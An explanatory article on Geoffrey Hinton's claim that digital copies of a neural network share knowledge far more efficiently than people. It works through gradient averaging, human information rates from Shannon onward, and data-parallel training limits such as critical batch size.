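# Averaging weights and gradients across copies of a neural network as a way of sharing knowledge

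## Hinton's argument that digital copies share knowledge better than people do

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. It stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters or connection strengths), each of which sets how strongly one simple unit in the network affects another. The biggest chatbots have roughly a trillion weights. Because the weights are numbers, an engineer can load the same set into many computers, let each copy of the network learn from different examples, and then average the copies' weights or the changes to the weights that each copy has calculated.

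Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this gives machines an enormous advantage over people. Copies of a network can pass billions or trillions of bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) to one another in a single exchange, while a person has to put knowledge into sentences that carry perhaps a hundred bits each. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence take over?*, the City of Hobart's announcement of a lecture he gave in Tasmania in January 2026. The sharing argument contributed a good deal to his alarm. In an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said he changed his mind at the beginning of 2023, when he concluded that neural networks on digital computers are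 a better form of computation than brains because they can share knowledge better.

### A network with two weights

To explain learning to Stewart, Hinton began with a network whose weights are small random numbers. Given a picture of a bird, it puts the chance of a bird at 50%. One way to train it is to strengthen one weight slightly, keep the change if the answer rises to 50.01%, and move on to another weight. This would work, but it would take far too long, because there are a trillion weights and each needs many changes. Backpropagation, which Hinton and others worked out in the 1980s, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, for all the weights at once. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is called the gradient. In each step of gradient descent, the program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A shift that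 helps with one picture may hurt with others, so in practice the program averages the gradient over a set of examples, called a batch.

The arithmetic fits on a café receipt. Take a network with two weights that predicts a bill:

bill = w₁ × coffees + w₂ × buns

The coffee and bun weights start at $1 and $2, and the true prices are $3 and $4. Copy A of the network processes a $6 receipt for two coffees. It predicts $2, which is $4 too low, so its squared error is 16. Its gradient is (−16, 0), so raising the coffee weight lowers the error steeply and changing the bun weight has no effect. Copy B processes an $8 receipt for two buns. It predicts $4, which is also $4 too low, so its squared error is again 16, and its gradient is (0, −16).

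Suppose each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights. Copy A on its own would move its coffee price to $2.60 and leave its bun price at $2 forever. If the copies instead exchange gradients and both apply the mean, (−8, −8), each reaches $1.80 for coffee and $2.80 for buns. Copy A makes slower progress on coffee than it would have alone, but both prices improve. Each further round with the same receipts closes 40% of the remaining gap. After ten rounds, both copies have both prices right to within two cents, even though copy A has never processed a receipt with a bun on it.

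### The argument

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that two digital machines with the same weights and the same input compute the same thing. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview published by the software company Sana, he pointed out that one can throw the computer away, keep the weights on a tape, and load them into a new machine to get the old network back. He calls knowledge in this form immortal because it outlives any particular piece of equipment.

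The same property lets a thousand copies run at once, each on a different part of the internet. Each copy computes how its own weights should change to learn from what it has just processed. Stewart wondered why copies of one network would not all come up with the same answer, and Hinton replied that on the same data they would. Sharing is useful only because the data differ. Averaging the changes works only because the copies started out identical, so a given place in the list refers to the same connection in every copy. (If copy B had put its bun price first and its coffee price second, each mean would have mixed a bun price with a coffee price.) All the copies then make the same averaged change, which leaves them identical again so they can repeat the process.

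People cannot share knowledge this way. A brain learns by exploiting the quirks of its own neurons, Hinton told Sana's interviewer, so "the weights in my brain are no good for any other brain". People instead use a version of what machine-learning researchers call distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. One person produces sentences, and another adjusts the connections in their own brain until they would have said much the same. Hinton considers this very inefficient. In a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he described to students a thousand newcomers who each take a different one of a thousand courses and share weights as they go. After a few years, each of them would know the content of all thousand courses.

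Hinton sometimes describes the copies as averaging their weights and sometimes as averaging their weight changes. The two are equivalent for copies that start from the same weights w, since the mean of w + a and w + b is w plus the mean of a and b. Hinton told Sana's interviewer that the copies train only briefly between exchanges. They start with the same weights, do "a tiny bit of learning", and share again.

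### The price in energy

Hinton came to this argument through a failed project. He said in the Sana interview that in his last couple of years at Google, he was looking for a way to run large language models on analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages instead of 0s and 1s. He hoped to cut their power use from something like a megawatt to the brain's 30 watts or so, a factor of more than 30,000. The attempt left him with a new respect for digital machines.

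In principle, analog hardware does save energy. An analog circuit can represent one number as a voltage and another as a conductance, and the current that flows is their product. A digital chip has to multiply with transistors, driven hard enough that each is clearly on or off. The summary of the Queen's lecture puts the difference at roughly 256 bit operations per multiplication, about what long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers takes (16 × 16). But no two analog circuits are exactly alike. A learning procedure that exploits one circuit's peculiarities produces weights that suit only that circuit, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Other researchers have adopted the term. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes a learning rule suited to such hardware and describes the same tradeoff, in which a program uses substantially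 less energy but cannot be copied to millions of machines.

Sharing knowledge this way requires digital computers, which need a lot of power and precise fabrication, and Hinton has always acknowledged this. An attendee's notes on his June 2025 lecture in Toronto, justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*, record him concluding that digital computation is preferable if energy is available. His claim is about what becomes possible with enough energy, so it is narrower than it often sounds in retelling. In many settings, a brain running on 30 watts still gains far more knowledge per joule than a digital computer.

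### From cortical columns to chatbots

Hinton made an early version of the comparison in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), where he was much more favourable to distillation than he was later. The paper describes an imaginary vision system, GLOM, made of many columns with identical weights, each responsible for one small patch of an image. Biologists object to such models because a brain has no obvious way to copy weights from one patch of cortex to another. In a section titled "Is the neocortex a giant distillery?", Hinton answered that the weights need not match as long as the columns compute the same function, and that distillation could bring this about. Each column shifts its predictions towards a consensus that includes the outputs of neighbouring columns, so its own connections gradually absorb knowledge from elsewhere. He judged this "not as effective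 as sharing weights" but thought that it "works quite well".

He even saw some advantages in it. The columns can receive inputs with different structures, which suits an eye whose resolution decreases away from the centre. And while the columns still differ, the average of their predictions is much better than any single column's prediction.

The paper also includes a calculation that shows the purpose of pooling. The human visual system has about 10¹³ synapses (the connections between neurons), but a child's eyes make only about 10⁹ fixations in ten years. That leaves ten thousand synapses for every training example, a ratio that would concern a statistician. If the system is divided into 10⁴ columns that teach one another, each column has only about 10⁹ synapses, while the pooled experience comes to about 10¹³ examples, or ten thousand per synapse. Hinton conceded that many of those examples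 are very highly correlated, so the true gain is smaller. The scheme was also speculation about a system that nobody had built.

In his abstract for a public lecture at Cambridge in May 2023, published on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton described a younger analog computer learning by mimicking the outputs of an older one and wrote that "education is a slow and painful process". Digital copies, he wrote, share what they have learned "very efficiently by averaging their weight changes". He had praised learning by mimicking outputs in 2021, but the two judgments can be reconciled because his 2023 criticism applies more to the channel than to distillation itself. Columns in one cortex would exchange rich patterns of activity, moment by moment, about an object in front of all of them, whereas two people have only words.

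The undated abstract of Hinton's MIT talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* uses much of the Cambridge wording. In it, Hinton also says that thousands of identical agents can work through thousands of datasets and average their weight changes, and that this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an exchange that the blog Digital Scholarship quotes, he told the television journalist Scott Pelley that a chatbot has about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more, which suggests that it has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

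The chatbots' breadth of knowledge could owe as much to backpropagation, or simply to the amount of text, as to sharing. The MIT abstract lists backpropagation as a second digital advantage, which in Hinton's view scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. A single machine could also read all the text that the copies read, although the time required makes this possibility seem purely theoretical. A training run that takes ten thousand copies one month would take a single copy, at the same speed, more than eight hundred years.

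### How the numbers vary

Hinton has given different figures for the size of the advantage. The abstract for his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In Hobart the following January, he compared a billion bits for an exchange between two digital agents with roughly a hundred for a sentence, a factor of ten million, according to the website summary Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Three weeks later, at Queen's, he put the factor in the billions. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of another talk, gives trillions of bits against the same hundred, a factor of more than ten billion. On the Big Technology podcast in 2026, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits of information",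 according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

Most of the spread probably reflects differences in the size of network Hinton had in mind. He seems to count one bit per weight, which is low, since a common format uses 16. The figure of a hundred bits for a sentence is less certain and is best taken as an order of magnitude, because it appears only in other people's summaries of his talks and in none of the three lecture abstracts. The summary of the Queen's lecture also gives a rate of about six bits a word, which would make the sentence about seventeen words long.

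These figures look odd beside the MIT abstract. If copies share millions or billions of times more efficiently than people but end up with only thousands of times more knowledge, then by Hinton's own estimates a great many of the extra bits never become extra knowledge.

### Message size, information content and what the receiver gains

In the podcast, Hinton treats a trillion connections, a trillion bits of information, and each copy benefiting from the experience of all the others as one fact. These are three different measurements, and a high value for one does not guarantee a high value for the others.

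Message size is the number of bits actually transmitted. In the café example, each copy sends two 16-bit numbers per round, for a total of 32 bits. Information content is the length in bits of the shortest description from which the receiver could reconstruct the message, given what it already has. The receiver's gain is what it can do after receiving the message that it could not do before. One can measure this gain by how much the receiver's error falls on examples that only the other copies have processed.

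In the café example, each message stays at 32 bits for all ten rounds. After two rounds, though, copy B can calculate all of copy A's later gradients itself, provided it can count on A's receipt staying the same, so the later messages give it no new information. Later exchanges still reduce the error, but by less each time. The first cuts copy A's squared error on the bun receipt from 16 to 5.76, and the tenth cuts it by only about 0.001.

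The gap between a message's size and its information content can be far wider with a large network. If one copy of a trillion-weight model reads a single sentence, computes the gradient and sends it at 16 bits a number, the message is 16 trillion bits long. But the receiving copy has the same weights and program, so it could have computed the same gradient from the sentence itself, as long as the calculation involves no chance. The message therefore gives it no more information than the sentence would, which Hinton estimates at about a hundred bits. Sending the gradient does save the receiver the calculation. That can be very useful when thousands of copies divide the work between them, but a count of bits does not measure it.

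The comparison between machines and people also uses two different measures. The hundred bits for a sentence is an estimate of its information content, which is what remains after removing everything predictable. The trillion bits for an exchange between copies is the size of the whole message, including anything predictable. An ordinary digital telephone line carries 64,000 bits a second, so a sentence that takes five seconds to say has a message size of 320,000 bits. Copies of a large network still send vastly more than that, but the number of weights doesn't show how much of the difference is information, or how much of that information is useful to the receiver.

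A short message can still be useful. "The bridge is out" is about 24 bits at six bits a word, but it can save an hour for a driver who already knows the roads.

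## What passes between people in speech and writing

Hinton's figure of roughly a hundred bits for a sentence agrees with the experiments Claude Shannon reported in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). The figure is low because a listener who knows the language can guess most of a sentence before hearing it.

### How many bits a sentence needs

Imagine a café that sends drink orders to its kitchen in binary digits. If its four drinks sell equally well, every order takes two bits: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Now suppose that half the customers want coffee, a quarter want tea, an eighth want cocoa and an eighth want juice. The café can send 0 for coffee, 10 for tea, 110 for cocoa and 111 for juice. The two rare drinks take an extra bit each, but the average order takes only 1.75 bits, and no other code can beat that. This average is the entropy of the orders. An outcome with probability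 p needs log₂(1/p) bits, so the entropy is

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. If every customer wanted coffee, the entropy would be zero, and the kitchen would learn nothing from an order.

The same reasoning works for letters. If all 26 were equally likely, each would need 4.70 bits. Shannon calculated how this falls as the receiver knows more about English. Knowing the true frequencies of the letters lowers it to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. He had no tables for longer sequences, so he relied on people, who know an enormous number of such patterns without being able to list them.

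Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, and gave the right answer after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations are still possible. In a larger experiment with samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the subject kept guessing until he found the right character. When he knew the preceding 100 characters, his first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses that each character of English, counting the space as a 27th letter, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A later experiment, in which people bet on the next character, gave about 1.3 bits.

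English words average 4.5 letters, so a 20-word sentence has about 110 characters, including spaces. It carries between 66 and 143 bits by Shannon's bounds, or 110 by his round figure of one bit per character. A receiver who knew the alphabet but nothing else about English would need more than 500 bits.

The bounds apply to the middle of a text, where the reader has plenty of context. The opening sentence of a letter from a stranger would carry more information. Shannon also noted that people are generally worse at predicting newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. These differences don't move the figure very far from a hundred.

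Claude Shannon described a way of sending text that shows how the receiver supplies the information that isn't sent. A subject guesses the text one letter at a time, and the sender transmits the correct letter where the guess was wrong and a dash where it was right. To recover the text, the receiver needs the subject's "identical twin", who would make all the same guesses. Two copies of a language model could serve as the subject and the twin, since they make the same predictions. Similarly, a hundred bits are enough for a sentence only because the speaker and the listener have each spent years learning the language.

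### Speech at 39 bits a second, or 13

In a 2019 study in *Science Advances*, Christophe Coupé and three colleagues compared recordings of speech in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables speakers produce per second by the number of bits each syllable carries. The languages ranged from five bits a syllable (a choice among 32 equally likely syllables) to eight (a choice among 256), according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an announcement from CNRS, the French national research agency. Yet nearly every language conveyed about 39 bits a second. That rate requires almost eight syllables a second in a five-bit language and about five in an eight-bit language.

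One of the researchers, Dan Dediu, told Language Magazine that Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about 50% more syllables a second than Vietnamese and Thai speakers, while English has about 11 times as many types of syllable as Japanese. Sign languages seem to follow the same pattern. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on the short-term memory that people use to produce speech, gives an average of about two signs a second. It suggests that signed and spoken languages convey similar amounts of information, since interpreters can translate between them as people talk.

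The estimate of 39 bits per second is probably too high. The researchers measured how well one can predict a syllable from the one before it, according to *Similar information rates across languages despite divergent speech rates*, ScienceBlog's copy of the CNRS announcement. A listener can also use everything said earlier. After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", the next word is almost certainly "tea", but someone who had heard only "of" could not guess it.

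Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that Coupé and his colleagues acknowledged that the true rate is lower. Zheng and Meister estimate that speech carries about 13 bits a second, assuming 160 words a minute (the recommended pace for narrating a presentation), five characters a word and one bit a character. At that pace, a 20-word sentence lasts seven and a half seconds and carries 100 bits, compared with about 290 at 39 bits a second. Differences in speaking speed may explain part of the gap, but ignoring context could easily account for most of it. In Shannon's experiments, the number of bits per character fell by more than half when the receiver knew the 100 preceding characters instead of just one.

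### Ten bits a second for everything else

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, make the broader claim that almost everything people do runs at about 10 bits a second. Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters, or ten bits, a second. They count one bit per character, rather than treating the 40 or 50 keys on the keyboard as equally likely choices, because expert typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

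Slow fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about five. Their figures are higher for reading English, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and for recognizing objects, at 30 to 50. Ten bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, as they say. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so even a fourfold error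 would hardly affect the contrast between the two rates.

These rates depend on what counts as a different action. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on implants that connect brains to computers, uses the same typist to explain this rule. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not.

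Some critics object that this leaves out most of what a nervous system does. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in the question, calculated that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. It assumed 14 major joint groups, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10). But this treats each joint as independent of the others and each sample as independent of the one before. Someone sitting at a desk moves little in a tenth of a second, so a good code would need fewer bits, just as the café's code needs fewer because coffee is popular.

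The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a better version of the objection in The New York Times (2024), saying that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to control their bodies. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, though. Conversation and reading are conscious tasks, so the low rate still applies to Hinton's comparison.

People may also learn a great deal without noticing. An apprentice who watches a potter for a month, for example, might absorb far more than the potter could put into words. Zheng and Meister answer this possibility with an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a range of angles that had shrunk from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this calculation covers only one simple regularity, and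 it leaves open how many bits an apprentice needs to learn what the potter's hands are doing.

### A lifetime of words

On a generous estimate, a person hears and reads eight hours of language a day for 80 years. At 160 words a minute, that is about 2.2 billion words. At Shannon's figure of one bit per character, it is about 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes.

The leading AI companies rarely publish how much text they use to train a model. Developers of some open models have reported using tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so ten trillion words is a reasonable round figure. That is 55 trillion bits at the same rate, or about 4,500 human lifetimes of listening and reading. The ratio is consistent with Hinton's statement that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. It somewhat exaggerates the difference in information, because the web contains many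 copies and near-copies of the same text, which add little new information. A person's conversations are also repetitive, though probably less so. People also learn from sights, sounds and their own actions, not only from words.

People forget most of what they hear. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated that a normal adult retains about a billion bits of information from experience, or 125 megabytes. Earlier estimates tended to start from the brain's physical structure. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes one method, which was to count the synapses, of which there may be between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, and assume that each holds a few bits. Landauer instead used measurements of how quickly people take information into long-term memory and lose it, along with analyses of how much they must remember to do what they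 do.

Lawrence Hunter responded to the estimate, and Landauer put his main clarification in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A billion bits is his estimate of what an adult has retained from experience, and a brain might have room for much more.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can store up to 50 terabytes, and calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Even with a generous allowance for what the genome contributes, the brain would have about ten thousand times more capacity than it needs. They suggest that this leaves plenty of room for inefficient storage. Landauer had speculated that spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively.

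Landauer's billion bits of memory, spread over 80 years, is about 0.6 bits for each waking second. Someone listening to a talk receives about 13 bits a second. This suggests that memory often limits what people learn from one another, and that a faster channel would not help much. Elon Musk has argued that people need a high-bandwidth connection to computers because talking and typing are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through such a connection at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already carry.

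### What a short sentence can do

The numbers so far support Hinton's view. The best argument against it is that counting bits undervalues language, because the effect of a sentence depends on what the listener already knows, as with the warning about the bridge.

Suppose an analyst is working on a spreadsheet of ten thousand numbers, and a colleague mentions that all the figures are in thousands. That remark carries perhaps 30 bits, yet it changes what the analyst believes about every number on the sheet. Sending the corrected spreadsheet would take far more bits to achieve the same thing.

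A pupil may think that 52 − 17 is 45 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A teacher who spots this can tell him to borrow a ten instead of swapping the digits, and that one sentence may fix hundreds of future answers. A page of correct sums would contain more information, but the pupil would have to find his own mistake. Much of the work is in choosing the sentence, which the teacher can do only by looking at what this pupil is doing wrong.

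*Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a blog post written with help from ChatGPT, argues that slow communication makes people more creative. Schools build on what pupils already know, and each pupil understands the material differently, so a society ends up with many intuitions about the same subject. This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence that the slowness is responsible. People would have different intuitions anyway, because they have different experiences.

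A thirty-bit message can pick out one of about a billion possibilities, but the listener must already be able to work out what each possibility would mean. The remark about thousands is useless to someone who doesn't have the spreadsheet. Arbitrary facts are also hard to compress. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits if the digits are random, so a thousand of them take about 33,000, which no teacher can get across in a sentence. A lot of knowledge is more like a list of phone numbers than a rule like subtraction, including the vocabulary of a language, the side effects of drugs, and the dates of court decisions. I expect language to compete best with weight sharing where most of the knowledge follows from a principle, and worst where there are many separate facts to learn.

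Like people, chatbots can convey a lot in a short, well-chosen sentence, and AI agents already exchange text. Copies of a network can therefore share weights and still communicate through language.

Writing also lets one author reach millions of readers. A book of 100,000 words carries about 550,000 bits. If a million people read it, together they receive 550 billion bits, just over half the trillion that Hinton attributes to an exchange between copies of a large network. Readers can also keep the book and look things up, so a society can use far more knowledge than any of its members could remember.

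But all million readers receive the same 550,000 bits, and each of them has to read the book to get them. At the reading speeds that Zheng and Meister give, this takes each reader about three and a half to five and a half hours, or roughly 500 years for the million readers together.

Printing also helps less in the case of Hinton's thousand students, who each take a different course. If each student wrote up their course as a 100,000-word book, reading the other 999 would take about 4,500 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work. A determined student could do that, but remembering the books would be harder. They would contain about 550 million bits, more than half of what Landauer estimated that an adult retains from all experience.

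## Copies that average gradients at every training step

Developers of large language models routinely use the method from the café example on a far larger scale. Engineers call it data-parallel training, and it is the closest current practice to the sharing that Hinton describes.

At the start of a step, all the copies hold the same weights. A program splits the batch so that each copy gets different text. If the batch is eight million tokens and there are a thousand copies, each copy gets 8,000 tokens. It predicts the tokens in its share, measures its error and uses backpropagation to compute its gradient. The machines then average the gradients using an operation called all-reduce, which combines a list of numbers from every machine and leaves the result on all of them. Each copy uses the mean gradient to make the same change to its weights, and the next step begins with new text. No copy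 can start that step until the mean is complete, so the faster copies have to wait for the slowest.

### Why many copies learn what one would have learned

Suppose K copies divide a batch of B examples equally, so that each has B/K of them. Write gᵢ for the gradient on example i, and Gₖ for the gradient that copy k computes, which is the mean over its own share. Then

Gₖ = (K/B) × (sum of gᵢ over copy k's share)

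(1/K) × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) = (1/B) × (sum of gᵢ over the whole batch)

The K cancels and the shares together make up the batch, so the mean of the copies' gradients is the gradient on the whole batch. In the café example, a single copy that averaged over both receipts would get (−8, −8), the same gradient the two copies got by exchanging and averaging (−16, 0) and (0, −16).

The proof assumes equal shares, although a weighted average corrects for unequal ones. It also assumes that the gradient on one example doesn't depend on the other examples in the share, which isn't true of some image networks. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits.

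With those reservations, K copies learn exactly what one copy would learn from the same K shares. A single machine can process the shares one after another, add up the gradients and change its weights only at the end, a standard technique called gradient accumulation. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, used it to study the effects of very large batches without running a separate copy for every share. Extra copies finish the work sooner, but they do the same total computation and must also send the gradients.

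Sharing gradients lets each copy learn much more than it would from its own share of the text, though a single copy with enough time to process all the text would learn just as much. A chatbot's broad knowledge comes from the amount of text used in training, and sharing makes it practical to process that text in months instead of centuries.

### The size of the message

Each copy of a trillion-weight network produces a gradient of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, at every training step if each number is stored in 16 bits.

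Each copy usually has to send about twice the size of its gradient. If a thousand copies all sent their gradients to one machine, it would have to receive two thousand terabytes, so engineers often arrange the copies in a ring instead. Each of the R copies divides its gradient into R pieces. The pieces go round the ring, and each copy adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. The completed sums then go round again so that every copy receives all of them. Each copy sends R − 1 pieces in each round, so for a gradient of M bytes it sends 2(R − 1)M/R bytes in total. This formula appears in *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), whose network was trained this way. The total hardly depends on the number of copies. With a thousand of them it is 1.998 times M, or about 3.2 × 10¹³ bits for the trillion-weight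 network, which is 32 times Hinton's figure of a trillion.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both the number of copies and the batch size for a set of smaller training runs. The runs used eight graphics processors, each with its own copy of a language model of up to a billion weights. With the largest batch, 2²¹ tokens (about 2.1 million), each copy processed about 262,000 tokens per step, and a run of 20 billion tokens took about 9,500 steps. If the copies passed their gradients round a ring as 16-bit numbers, each copy of the largest model sent 28 billion bits per step and about 270 trillion over the run.

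The links inside a data centre can handle these quantities. The network in the seismic paper has an 800-megabyte gradient, and the links between its processors carry 1.8 terabytes a second, so an exchange takes about a millisecond. The exchange delays training very little, because the processors start sending the finished parts of the gradient while still calculating the rest. A trillion-weight network is too large for one processor, so engineers divide each copy among many processors, and each processor exchanges only its own part of the gradient.

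Over a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second, one copy of the trillion-weight network would take almost four days to send its messages for a single step. People training across distant machines therefore compress the gradients or let the copies take many steps between exchanges.

### Why each extra copy helps less

The more the copies' gradients differ, the more copies can usefully share a batch. If every example gave the same gradient, a second copy would contribute nothing.

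McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured the difference with a quantity called the gradient noise scale. Let G be the true gradient, which one would get by averaging over every possible example. The gradient on a single example differs from G, and the variance measures by how much. In its simplest form, the noise scale is

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

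Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the single-example gradients. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances for all the weights, and |G|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in G. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so when B equals the noise scale, the noise in the batch's gradient is as large as the true gradient. If the batch is much smaller than that, its gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. Once the batch is much larger than the noise scale, its gradient is nearly exact and more examples barely improve it.

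Suppose that half the café's customers pay a dollar too much and the other half pay a dollar too little. The four equally likely receipts are then $5 and $7 for two coffees and $7 and $9 for two buns. At the starting prices of $1 and $2, tr(Σ) is 144 and |G|² is 128, so the noise scale is about 1. By the time each price is only ten cents too low, tr(Σ) has fallen to 16.3 and |G|² to 0.32, so the noise scale is 51. Two copies would be plenty at the start, but fifty would be useful near the end, because the average gradient shrinks as the prices approach their true values while the customers' errors stay the same size.

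McCandlish and colleagues found the same trend in real networks, where the noise scale usually rose during training. Across eight tasks, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. A small network that learned to reproduce pictures of house numbers could use only about 20 images at a time, whereas agents learning the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2 could use at least 10 million observations. The noise scale was much lower in a one-against-one version of the game, and the researchers suspected that this was because the full game has a greater variety of situations. Averaging gradients across copies is more useful when the copies' experiences differ more.

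The copies can measure the noise scale with almost no extra computation. The squared length of a batch's gradient is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so the gradient from one copy's small share of the batch tends to be longer than the mean gradient of all the copies. Data-parallel training already produces both gradients, and their squared lengths are enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). Aach and colleagues used this method in more than 400 training runs.

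### Steps against examples

If the batch grows, the network needs fewer steps to reach a given level of performance but has to process more examples. McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off with the equation

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps and E the number of examples. Smin is the number of steps that would be needed with an unlimited batch, and Emin is the number of examples that would be needed with a tiny one. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

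Take a language model for which Smin is 10,000 steps and Emin is 10 billion tokens. Its critical batch is a million tokens. If each copy processes 10,000 tokens per step, the equation gives these figures:

| Copies | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 100 | 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
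| 10,000 | 100 million | 10,100 | 1.01 trillion |

Going from 10 copies to 100 cuts the number of steps by 82% and increases the computation by 82%, which is worthwhile if finishing sooner matters more than saving computation. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies cuts the number of steps by only another 8% and takes more than nine times as much computation.

Adding more copies cannot bring the number of steps below 10,000 in this example, because part of learning has to happen in sequence. The gradient describes the effect of small changes from the current weights, so after the weights move, the copies must compute a new one. In the original café, the copies closed 40% of the gap in each round, and adding a thousand more with the same kinds of receipt would still have given (−8, −8) in the first round. A step two and a half times as long would have corrected both prices in one round, but only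 because the example is so simple. In a large network, a step that is too long increases the error.

### The limit for language models

The 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent and an error that curves equally in every direction. Neither assumption holds for language models, which developers usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both methods adjust the step size separately for each weight.

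Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took versions of two open language models, with one billion and seven billion weights, saved at various points in training. From each version they started several runs with different batch sizes and trained them on two billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose final loss (the error on predicting the next token) was at most 0.01 worse than with any smaller batch. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curve was similar for both models. The noise scale gave estimates that were too low by several orders of magnitude.

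Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale was too low for language models, but by much less. They attribute part of the disagreement to different definitions. Merrill and colleagues accepted any batch size at which the loss recovered after a fixed amount of text, which allows larger batches than a test of how efficiently the network learns. The noise scale is more useful for explaining why batch size has a limit than for predicting that limit.

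Merrill and colleagues then used their measurements to plan a training run. They started with 1,024 documents per batch, doubled that after 168 billion tokens and doubled it again after 503 billion. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the batch at 1,024, and the final loss was slightly lower, though the small-batch run scored slightly better on a set of question-answering tests. A run with 4,096 documents per batch from the beginning took 75% fewer steps and finished with a loss only 0.002 above the small-batch run's, so exceeding the limit early on did surprisingly little harm.

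Zhang and colleagues looked at what sets the limit. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and defined the critical batch as the size at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. When they held the amount of text constant, ten times as many weights raised the critical batch by only about 22%, according to the curve they fitted. The amount of text mattered much more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as

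critical batch = 22.91 × D^0.47

with both the batch and the training text D in tokens. Ten times as much text therefore supports about three times as many copies, if each copy's share stays the same. The run then needs more than three times as many steps, so adding copies can't keep the training time constant as the text grows.

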